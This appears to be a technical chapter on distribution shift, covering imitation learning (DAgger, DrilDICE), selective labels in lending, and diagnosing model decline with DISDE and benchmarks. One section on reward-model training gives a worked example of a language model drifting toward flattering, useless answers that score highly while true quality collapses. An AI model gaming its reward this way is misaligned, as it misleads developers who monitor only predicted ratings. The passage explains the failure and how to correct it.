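Robust optimisation is simpler when the records show what every action would have achieved. Suppose a baker earns 2 on each loaf sold and loses 1 on each loaf left over. Customers want 100 loaves on dry days and 40 on rainy days, and 80% of past days were dry. Baking 100 loaves earns 200 on a dry day and 20 on a rainy one, while baking 40 always earns 80. The baker can calculate these earnings from past demand, whatever quantity he baked, so he needs no action weights. Baking 100 is better as long as more than a third of days are dry. It therefore remains the robust choice if the share of rainy days can triple to 60%, but not if it can quadruple to 80%.

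This advantage disappears if the baker often sold out, because his records then contain sales instead of demand. He may also have two conflicting forecasts of future demand. If he thinks both are roughly right, he can draw a transport set around each and guard only against the demand patterns in both sets, which is less pessimistic than using either set alone.

Preference training of language models involves a similar choice of set. In direct preference optimisation, developers train a model on pairs of answers to a prompt, each labelled with the answer a person preferred. Future users may send different prompts, which is covariate shift, or prefer different answers to the same prompts, which is concept shift. A KL set over whole comparisons allows both, and its worst case gives the most weight to the comparisons that the model fits worst. Some of these represent users with unusual needs,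 but others are labelling mistakes. Developers can reduce the weight on mistakes by sorting the comparisons into groups, for instance by type of prompt, and letting only the groups' shares vary, but the set then no longer covers changes within a group.

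## When decisions change the inputs or the records

In the job-training example, the agency's future applicants are the same people whichever rule it chooses. Many other policies affect the inputs they later receive or the outcomes that are recorded. A steering program that lets the car drift towards the edge of the road must then steer from there, and a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

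### Small errors over many steps

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner uses records of the states the expert encountered and the action the expert took in each to fit a model that predicts the action from the state. A state is the input x at one step of a task, such as the camera image that reaches a car's controller. The expert's policy is the past policy π_b. The expert spends a share p(x) of steps in state x, and the learned policy spends a share q(x) there once it takes over. The learned policy's mistakes move q away from p, although the right action in each state stays the same.

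Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t, in the states that the expert reaches. Until its first disagreement, the learner sees what the expert would have seen, so the first disagreement falls on step t with probability at most ε_t. In the worst case the learner never recovers, and it pays an extra cost of 1 at that step and every later one. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

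$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the average of the ε_t. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. A test on the expert's own states would find only Tε = 0.1 errors per attempt.

Some tasks reach this bound. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues revisit an example from Ross and Bagnell with a starting state, a good state and a bad state. The expert moves straight to the good state and stays there. The learner copies the expert perfectly in the good state, but 10% of the time it moves to the bad state at the first step and never returns. Averaged over the expert's 100 steps, its error rate is 0.1/100 = 0.001. But in a tenth of its own attempts it makes 100 errors, so it averages 10 errors per attempt.

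The loss is smaller when errors are equally likely at every step and a second mistake can undo the first. A formula by Kääriäinen (2006) for a sequence-prediction task of this kind gives about 4.7 errors for the same ε and T, still 47 times as many as one would expect from the test on the expert's states.

Reweighting the expert's records cannot prevent these losses, because the expert never visited the bad state and the records therefore contain no examples from it to reweight.

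### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, fill this gap by collecting more records. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and fit a policy to the records.
2. Run the fitted policy, optionally letting the expert take some of the actions, and record the states it reaches.
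3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the records and fit a new policy to all of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The relevant error rate ε is now the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert in the states that the learner itself reaches. The new bound comes from considering runs in which the learner controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest. Letting the learner control one more step changes the cost only if the two disagree there, and then it adds at most u, the largest extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over right after it. Over all T steps, the extra cost is at most uTε.

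If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. If one mistake can add as much cost as five bad steps before the expert has recovered from it, the bound is 0.5. But if mistakes are irreversible, as when a car leaves the road, expert labels for what follows are of little use, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10.

The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also assumes the same ε in both cases. An error rate of 0.001 on the learner's own states is harder to achieve, because a single policy has to copy the expert both in the middle of the road and near its edge. DAgger's guarantee uses the error of the best policy in the class over all the states visited during training. It also adds a constant that does not grow with T, as long as the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. This constant could easily exceed 0.1,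 although further rounds reduce it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, a linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space, using a small version of the screen image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from a human expert, because the laps were similar and included no recoveries from mistakes. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, it never fell off after 15 rounds.

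The other game was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies reached such positions, and the planner labelled them. These policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help with the next. Accuracy was 82% when it read each letter separately, 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues note that the policy influences only a small part of the input here, since most of the input is the image of the letter.

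DAgger requires running an imperfect policy, which is harmless in a game but could injure patients in a hospital. Doctors could instead review the policy's proposed prescriptions without carrying them out, but the records would then contain only the states that result from the doctors' own decisions.

### How the loss function changes the effect of length

The T²ε bound takes the error rate per step as given. A result by Foster and colleagues (2024) instead starts from the number of demonstrations. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it for a learner that minimises the log loss, which is the sum of −log π(a|x) over all recorded steps. This sum measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits complete trajectories and not just separate decisions. With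 n demonstrations and a finite class Π that contains the expert's policy, the learned policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi_b}\big)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}.$$

Here D_H is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's distribution of trajectories differs from the expert's. If the total reward for a trajectory lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most D_H. With 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 0.045 with 95% confidence, regardless of trajectory length.

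This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so for a fixed number of demonstrations the error per step can fall as T rises. The scales also differ, because Ross and Bagnell let the total cost grow with T, while here the total reward never exceeds 1.

The result requires the policy class to contain the expert's policy. The complexity of the class must also not grow with T, which rules out fitting a separate policy for every step. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the class does not contain the expert's policy, minimising the log loss can select a policy whose squared distance from the expert is of order ε²T, even if the best policy in the class is within a squared distance of ε². If the best squared distance is 0.001 and T = 100, the selected policy's could be of order 0.1.

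This matters for language models, which learn by the same method. Each word or word fragment is an action, and the text so far is the state. A small model trained to copy a larger one may be unable to represent it exactly, and the same is true of any model trained on all the text on the internet.

Better algorithms help only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues modify the log loss so that the squared distance exceeds the best possible by a factor of about T. They prove that no objective that sums separate losses for each step can do substantially better. Another estimator keeps the factor constant regardless of task length, but it is impractical to compute. They also show that, for one common family of models, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

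Continuous actions cause a more serious problem. If the expert turns a wheel by 10 degrees and the learner by 10.01, the actions are almost the same, but the Hellinger distance treats them as completely different. The log-loss guarantee therefore does not carry over to most robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic learner's errors can grow exponentially with T. An error that grew by 10% per step, for instance, would be almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

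This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the records which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well on the recorded states destabilises at least one of the systems.

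The theorem holds for any training algorithm that learns this kind of policy from the same records, however sophisticated. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore studies changes to how the policy acts and how the expert collects data. Action chunking means choosing several actions at once and carrying them out before looking at the state again, which gives errors fewer chances to affect later decisions. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built to be difficult, in which ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which draws its actions at random from a flexible learned distribution, did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread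 out. However, if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case.

### Weighting by long-run state frequencies

The density ratio r(x) for a one-off decision compares two populations that the policy does not affect. In a sequential problem, the policy's earlier actions influence later states, so the ratio has to compare long-run frequencies of states.

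Multiplying the action weights along a trajectory is correct in principle but quickly becomes impractical. If past practice chose each of two actions half the time and the new policy always chooses one of them, every matching step has a weight of 2. After ten steps the combined weight is 1,024, and only about one recorded trajectory in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. Stationary-distribution correction avoids the product by giving each recorded state and action the weight

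$$\frac{d_\pi(x,a)}{p(x,a)},$$

where d_π(x,a) is the share of steps on which policy π would be in state x and take action a in the long run, and p(x,a) is the share in the records.

The learner can infer d_π from recorded transitions, even if the records contain states in the wrong proportions. Suppose an experienced caseworker advises clients every month. Under her advice, 30% of unemployed clients find work each month and 10% of employed clients lose it. In the long run these flows balance, so the unemployed share v satisfies 0.3v = 0.1(1 − v), which gives v = 25%. But employed clients seldom visit the office, so 60% of the records are of unemployed people. The correction weights those records by 0.25/0.6 ≈ 0.42 and the records of employed people by 0.75/0.4 ≈ 1.88. A model fitted with these weights copies the caseworker most closely in the situations she meets most often.

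Seo and colleagues combine this idea with robust optimisation in DrilDICE. They assume that the recorded actions are the expert's but that the states do not appear as often as the expert would visit them, for instance because cameras in different rooms record at different rates. The method does not address noisy demonstrations or changes in how the environment responds to actions. The shift DrilDICE addresses comes from data collection, whereas the one DAgger addresses comes from the learner's own mistakes. The two shifts can occur together, and the first can hide the second. In the three-state example, suppose only 0.1% of the records come from the starting state, instead of 1%. The learner's measured error falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and multiplying by T² gives 1, although the true loss is still 10.

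DrilDICE solves

$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}[C_\pi(x)]-\xi D(d\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

where C_π(x) is the learner's error in copying the expert in state x, D measures the distance from the recorded frequencies p, and ξ sets the penalty for distance. The frequencies d must also satisfy the flow condition

$$d(x')=(1-\gamma)\rho_0(x')+\gamma\sum_{x,a}P(x'\mid x,a)\,d(x,a).$$

The flow condition requires every visit to a state to be either a start there, with probability ρ₀, or an arrival from another state. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Without this condition, the worst case could put all its weight on one state, even if no policy would stay there.

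The program assigns each state x a number ν(x) to enforce the flow condition. For a recorded move from x to x′, it calculates e = C_π(x) + γν(x′) − ν(x). With the chi-squared distance, the record's weight is max(0, 1 + e/ξ), so records with a larger e have more influence. The program alternates between updating ν and refitting the policy to the weighted records.

In a small grid with four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the records from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, behaviour cloning scored 88.5 on average and 55.3 in its worst quarter of attempts. DrilDICE scored 95.0 on average and 80.2 in its worst quarter.

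Harder tests used three simulated robots that hop, walk or run. Some datasets over- or under-represented particular states or actions, and others contained steps mostly from certain parts of each demonstration. The table shows scores averaged over all settings of each type, with five repetitions per setting.

| Method | Altered shares of states or actions (18 settings) | Altered timing (12 settings) |
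|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 29 | 28 |
| Matching the recorded state frequencies | 25 | 27 |
| Worst case over all state frequencies | 25 | 24 |
| Worst case within a radius, no flow condition | 30 | 25 |
| Best case with flow condition | 8 | 12 |
| DrilDICE | 57 | 46 |

DrilDICE had the highest score in 17 of the 18 settings in the first column and 11 of the 12 in the second. But the averages don't show some failures. When the records came mostly from late in the running robot's demonstrations, DrilDICE scored only 5.7 and behaviour cloning scored 2.4.

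The stated objective does not fully explain these gains. The records contain only the expert's actions, so only the expert's own frequencies satisfy the flow condition exactly. For the caseworker, these are 25% unemployed and 75% employed. The maximum over d then has only one candidate, so the worst case and the best case should produce the same policy, and the choice of distance should not matter.

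In the four-room test the two methods did come close, at 95.0 and 94.2. With the robots they were far apart, and changing the distance lowered DrilDICE's average in the first column from 57 to about 40. The likely reason is that a neural network for ν enforces the flow condition only approximately, and the program also replaces the starting states with a sample of all recorded states. DrilDICE clearly helped on these tasks, but the tests do not show that it helped by guarding against the worst plausible state frequencies.

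### Outcomes recorded only for approved applicants

Whether reweighting can correct for selective labels, the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants, depends on how the lender chose whom to approve.

Suppose half of 1,000 applicants have a steady income and half an irregular one. If everyone received a loan, 95% of the first group and 67% of the second would repay, or 81% overall. The lender approved 80% of the steady group and 20% of the irregular group. Within each group, approval depended only on whether money was left that month, which has nothing to do with repayment. Of the 500 borrowers, 447 repaid, or 89%. Weighting each borrower by one over the group's approval rate gives

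$$\frac{380\times1.25+67\times5}{1000}=0.81,$$

which is the correct rate for all applicants.

Now suppose that loan officers approved only the applicants with irregular incomes who showed them a signed job contract, and that nobody recorded the contracts. Applicants with contracts make up a fifth of the irregular-income group and repay 95% of the time, while the rest would repay only 60% of the time. The approval rates and the weights are the same as before, but the weighted estimate is now 95% for the irregular-income group and for applicants overall. If the lender earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 40 on each default, lending to everyone with an irregular income appears to earn 7.5 per loan but actually loses 6.5. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the weights correct only the mix of recorded inputs, and applicants with and without contracts have the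 same recorded inputs.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for sample selection, such as reweighting, often fail even when the records include every reason for approval. If officers always reject a certain kind of applicant, there is no overlap in actions and no borrower of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose adding artificial outcomes for cases on which experts consistently agree. The model then learns what the experts know if their agreement reflects expertise, but it would also learn any prejudice they share. Where the agreement might reflect such a prejudice, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the added cases only to evaluate models.

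#### Using differences between decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, evaluate a model without estimating the missing outcomes. Their method, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. A lender that assigns applicants to officers at random could apply it as follows:

1. Find the most lenient officer, who might approve 900 of 1,000 applicants.
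2. Choose the approval rate at which to test the model, such as 70%.
3. Among the 900 approved applicants, remove the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest.
4. Count the defaults among the remaining 700 and divide by 1,000.

If 35 of the 700 approved applicants default, the model's failure rate is 3.5% of all 1,000 applicants. A stricter officer who also approves 700 of 1,000 applicants but has 60 defaults has a failure rate of 6%. The comparison is fair even if the officers noticed things that nobody recorded, because random assignment gives both officers similar applicants and the method counts only actual defaults.

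The calculation assumes that the model would also reject the 100 people whom the lenient officer rejected. If the model would approve some of them, their outcomes are still missing. The method also cannot test a model at a higher approval rate than the most lenient officer's. It compares finished models but does not supply the missing outcomes needed to train one. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) and Lakkaraju and colleagues with proposing better ways to evaluate predictions when the data have both selective labels and unrecorded reasons.

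D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarify and improve on common shortcuts for evaluating a system with selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated the methods in a criminal justice setting. According to D'Amour, the core problem is that the data come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve.

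#### Approving some applicants at random

The lender can get the missing outcomes by approving a few applicants regardless of the officers' opinions. If it lends to 50 randomly chosen applicants with irregular incomes, the estimated repayment rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The true rate of 67% is about two standard errors below the 80% that the lender needs to break even. The expected loss on the 50 loans is 325, which is less than the lender would lose by making 100 such loans under the mistaken estimate.

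Random approvals matter most when the lender keeps retraining its model on its own decisions. Defaults in a wrongly approved group correct the model, but a wrongly rejected group produces no repayment data, so that error can last indefinitely.

### Language models trained against a reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They fit the reward model to human judgements of answers from a starting model, then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Each answer is an action by the language model and, together with the prompt, an input to the reward model. Every change in the language model's answers is therefore a covariate shift for the reward model, even if users keep sending the same prompts.

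Developers usually add a penalty of θ times the KL divergence from the starting model π_b. The best policy under this objective has the action weights

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}\;\propto\;e^{\hat R(x,a)/\theta},$$

where R̂ is the predicted rating. These are the worst-case weights for a KL uncertainty set with the sign reversed, so this training gives more weight to answers that appear to do well, including those that the reward model overrates.

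Suppose 70% of the starting model's answers are good and have a true rating of 1, and 29% are poor and have a true rating of 0. The remaining 1% are flattering but useless. Their true rating is also 0, but the reward model predicts 3 because its training data included so few of them. The table shows what happens as the developers weaken the penalty.

| Penalty θ | Flattering answers | Average predicted rating | Average true rating |
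|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 8% | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 1.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2.95 | 0.02 |

Mild training improves the answers because it mostly replaces poor ones with good ones. Further training makes them worse while the predicted rating keeps rising, so developers who monitor only the reward model would think the answers were still improving. Testing the reward model on held-out answers from the starting model would also reveal little, since it rates 99% of those answers correctly.

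Developers can calculate the weights exactly, because both language models assign a probability to every answer. They could reweight the old judgements towards the new answers and refit the reward model. At θ = 0.5, however, each flattering answer would have a weight of about 42, and 1,000 judgements would have an effective sample size of about 54. Reweighting also cannot help with a kind of answer that nobody has judged.

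Collecting new judgements of the trained model's answers works better, for the same reason that DAgger does. A sample of 1,000 answers at θ = 0.5 contains about 425 flattering ones, compared with 10 in the original sample. If the refitted reward model gives flattering answers their true rating of 0, training again from the starting model with θ = 0.25 produces good answers 99% of the time. The new policy may then produce another kind of answer that the reward model overrates, in which case the developers have to repeat the process. A stronger penalty reduces the need for new judgements but also limits how much the answers can improve.

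## Which shifts occur in practice, and whether the corrections help

Reweighting the employment agency's records helps if the mix of applicants has changed, but not if the same kinds of applicants now respond differently to training. The agency should find out what has changed before choosing a correction. Some checks need only a sample of future inputs, while others also need outcomes.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

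The classifier that estimates density ratios can also test for covariate shift. The agency pools equal numbers of past and future applicants, trains the classifier on half the pool to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If both populations have the same input distribution, the classifier can beat 50% only by chance, and with 400 held-out cases its accuracy will rarely exceed 55%. In the job-training example, the best classifier labels the short-term unemployed "past" and everyone else "future", and it is right 75% of the time.

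A two-sample test on many inputs has to compare the samples in many respects at once. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites Rabanser and colleagues (2019), who studied how to combine these tests with methods that first reduce the inputs to fewer variables.

Inputs can change clearly without making the policy perform worse. If the future shares of the three groups were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, as in an earlier example, the classifier would be right 80% of the time even though "offer to all" would remain the best threshold rule. With very large samples, the test will also detect differences too small to matter.

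The agency can make the test more relevant by running it only on applicants for whom the candidate policies disagree. "Offer to all" and "long only" disagree about the short-term and medium-term unemployed. In the records, the short-term unemployed outnumber the medium-term by two to one. The ratio would be the same with future shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so the restricted classifier would do no better than chance. With the actual future shares, it would be right 76% of the time, a correct signal that the agency should reconsider its choice.

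### Checking overlap and concentrated weights

The classifier's probabilities also reveal gaps in the records. If an applicant's probability of coming from the future sample is close to 1, the records contain hardly any similar applicants.

The effective sample size can miss such a gap because it depends only on the weights of people in the records. Suppose school leavers make up 20% of future applicants but none of the records. The other groups' density ratios all shrink by a fifth, which leaves the estimated effective sample size of 1,000 records unchanged at 472. The average ratio is more informative because it falls from 1 to 0.8, the share of future applicants whose group appears in the records. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the drop.

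It also helps to calculate what share of the total weight is in the few heaviest records. In the earlier example where past practice had trained only 10% of the long-term unemployed, ten of the 1,000 records have 30% of the weight in an estimate for "offer to all". If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, chance variation among those ten people alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.95, nearly as large as the difference between the two policies. The agency could remove these records one at a time and see whether its preferred policy changes.

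### Splitting a fall in performance

Once some later outcomes are available, an analyst can estimate how much of a model's decline comes from changed inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this, called DISDE, for models that predict outcomes, such as whether an applicant will find work.

Let L_p(x) be the model's average error for cases with inputs x under the historical relation between inputs and outcomes, and let L_q(x) be its average error under the future relation. The two are comparable only for kinds of case that occur in both populations. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared population, with density

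$$m(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high only where both populations have many cases. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_q]-\mathbb{E}_p[L_p]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m[L_p]-\mathbb{E}_p[L_p]}_{\text{harder familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m[L_q-L_p]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[L_q]-\mathbb{E}_m[L_q]}_{\text{rare or new cases}}.$$

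The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the model's average error on held-out records and on future cases with known outcomes.
2. Train a classifier to tell past inputs from future ones, and use it to estimate r(x).
3. Weight the records in proportion to r/(1 + r) and the future cases in proportion to 1/(1 + r), so that both samples resemble the shared population.
4. Calculate both weighted average errors, and subtract neighbouring terms.

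Unlike r(x) itself, these weights cannot become extremely large, because neither expression exceeds 1.

Suppose the agency's model has the following error rates, and that only the medium-term unemployed have become harder to predict.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the records | 10% | 20% | 30% | |
| Error in the future | 10% | 30% | 30% | |
| Historical share | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 15.0% (historical errors) |
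| Shared population | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 19.7% (historical), 25.2% (future) |
| Future share | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 28.0% (future errors) |

The error rises by 13 percentage points, of which 4.7 come from harder but familiar cases, 5.5 from changed outcomes, and 2.8 from cases that were rare in the records.

How the decline is split between inputs and outcomes depends partly on definitions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides it into two parts and measures the effect of changed outcomes in the future population instead of a shared one. In the example, this assigns 7 points to inputs and 6 to outcomes. The method also searches for subgroups with large declines, after an expert has set the minimum subgroup size and the smallest decline worth investigating. Here it would be useful to know that outcomes changed only among the medium-term unemployed.

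#### Cases with known causes

Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on employment predictions from American census data, using shifts they created themselves. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The simplest of their bootstrap methods gives standard errors that are all below 1 point.

| Historical and future populations | Harder familiar cases | Changed outcomes | Rare or new cases |
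|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education omitted | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 only, to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Mostly people up to 25, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

In the West Virginia case, accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so their chance of employment differs from that of people of the same age and sex in West Virginia. Adding education to the West Virginia records raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

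The two age cases are covariate shifts, and DISDE correctly attributes almost nothing to changed outcomes. Cai and colleagues collected data on all ages for the model trained only on young people, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other case, where older people were under-represented, reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. This is a large gain on real inputs and outcomes, but the researchers created the shift by selecting people by age, a single recorded input. The 80% is also hard to reconcile with the 73% from training on all ages in the first case, so part of the gain may come from something other than reweighting.

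Corrections may not be able to reverse a fall in performance caused by changed inputs. Older adults' employment may be harder to predict, for example. Similarly, a policy's value can fall when the future population contains fewer people who benefit from training. DISDE measures the fall in performance, not the model's regret.

### Why the diagnosis needs future outcomes

The agency can estimate L_p(x) from its records, but L_q(x) depends on outcomes that occur after the change. Without those outcomes, the agency can only reweight the historical errors to the future shares. This gives 22% in the example, which would be right if there were no concept shift, but the true error is 28%. The records and future inputs are the same with or without concept shift, so no analysis of them could show whether it has occurred. *Explanation Shift* cites theorems that it is impossible to predict a model's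 decline from unlabelled data.

A small sample of outcomes may not be enough to distinguish an error of 22% from one of 28%. With 50 future outcomes, the measured error has a standard error of about 6 points, as large as the gap. With 400, the standard error is about 2 points, which is usually small enough to detect the gap.

To evaluate a policy, the agency also needs outcomes for similar applicants with and without training. If it trains only the long-term unemployed, its new data cover them only with training and everyone else only without it. The data can show that the long-term unemployed now earn less after training than their predecessors did, but not whether training has stopped working or jobs have become scarcer for everyone. To find out, the agency has to keep assigning training at random to some applicants.

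### What real shifts look like

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE to naturally occurring shifts between places and years. Their collection, WhyShift, has three datasets from the American Community Survey, on income, moving house and public health insurance. Its other two datasets cover the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The table shows the cases they examined most closely. The inputs' contribution is calculated from the reported percentages.

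| Prediction and change of population | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed outcomes | Points due to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 |
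| Health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 |

Concept shift is a larger problem than changed inputs in every move between places, but changed inputs still account for 6 to 9 points in two of those moves. Among the natural shifts, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that changed inputs were the larger problem only in comparisons over time.

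Across a larger set of pairs, the paper reports that concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs with a fall of more than 8 points, but its introduction puts the share at 80%. The paper is also unclear about which pairs these figures cover. It gives 169 both as the number of pairs with such a fall and as the number of possible pairs in its chosen settings, yet one of those settings has a fall of only 6.4 points. Either percentage supports the conclusion that concept shift was more common.

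These percentages describe only the shifts that caused large falls in performance. A flexible model with plenty of data may handle many covariate shifts with little loss, and those cases would not pass the 8-point threshold.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025), a version of the same study, extends the comparison to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds that concept shift is the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,650 shifts from one American state to another in the three survey datasets. It also concludes that concept shift is common in tabular data, and that covariate shift is more typical of images. A picture usually contains everything needed to label it, but a table omits many things that affect a person's income or health. The three studies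 share authors and several datasets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

#### Concept shift from a missing input

The income model's failure in Puerto Rico shows how a missing input can produce concept shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and income differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. They suspected that language mattered, so they added each person's English proficiency from the survey. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

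Accuracy in California stayed at about 81% with the new input, so someone choosing inputs by their usefulness in the historical data would have had little reason to include it. The input also brought no significant improvement when the same model moved from California to South Dakota.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the records contain. If they omit people's English proficiency, the same education and occupation appear to lead to different incomes in the two places. Recording proficiency turns much of this difference into a change in the mix of people, which reweighting could address.

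### A deployed sepsis model

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, an American supplier of health-record software. Hundreds of hospitals have used the model. Cai and colleagues cite an evaluation by Wong and colleagues, who found that it performed "substantially worse" in use than Epic had claimed.

Covariate shift is only one possible cause of that gap. The hospital's patients may have differed from those in the vendor's data, but doctors may also have treated or recorded sepsis differently, or the vendor may have tested the model too favourably. A hospital could test the first explanation by reweighting the vendor's records to resemble its own patients and checking whether the model's accuracy falls by the same amount. It would need the vendor's individual records for the reweighting and its own patients' outcomes to measure the remaining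 gap.

### Corrections that use future inputs

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues (2021), collected real shifts to test whether special training methods outperform ordinary training. In one task, a model identifies land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the mix of world regions also changes.

Cai and colleagues used this task to examine domain-adversarial training (DANN). This method uses unlabelled future images to train a neural network so that its representations of old and future images are hard to tell apart, without weighting the old images. The table splits the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with each network's representations of the images as the inputs.

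| Training | Harder familiar cases | Changed outcomes | Rare or new cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN removed most of the shift in inputs, as intended, but created a shift in outcomes of nearly the same size. It was no more accurate than ordinary training on the new images. If farmland is more common in the new images, for example, a network that must make both sets look alike may have to describe some of the new farmland as if it were forest. Weighting avoids this problem because it leaves the inputs unchanged. Cai and colleagues add that Sagawa and colleagues found no meaningful gain in robustness from special training methods on this task.

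The natural shifts above provide little evidence on whether density-ratio weighting helps. WhyShift includes several methods that reweight records, but most of them balance outcomes or groups instead of matching the records to a particular future population. The reweighting methods performed about as well as the ordinary tree-based model they started from. The birth-weight study by Zhang and colleagues did use future inputs, and full weights gave slightly worse predictions than no weights.

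### Robust training without future inputs

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks from areas such as lending, medicine and education. The methods had no information about the test population, so the benchmark can test robust optimisation but not reweighting.

Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which a well-tuned tree-based model lost accuracy. The median loss was about 5 points, but losses varied widely.

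| Prediction | What differs in the test population | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
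| Income | Region | 1.3 |

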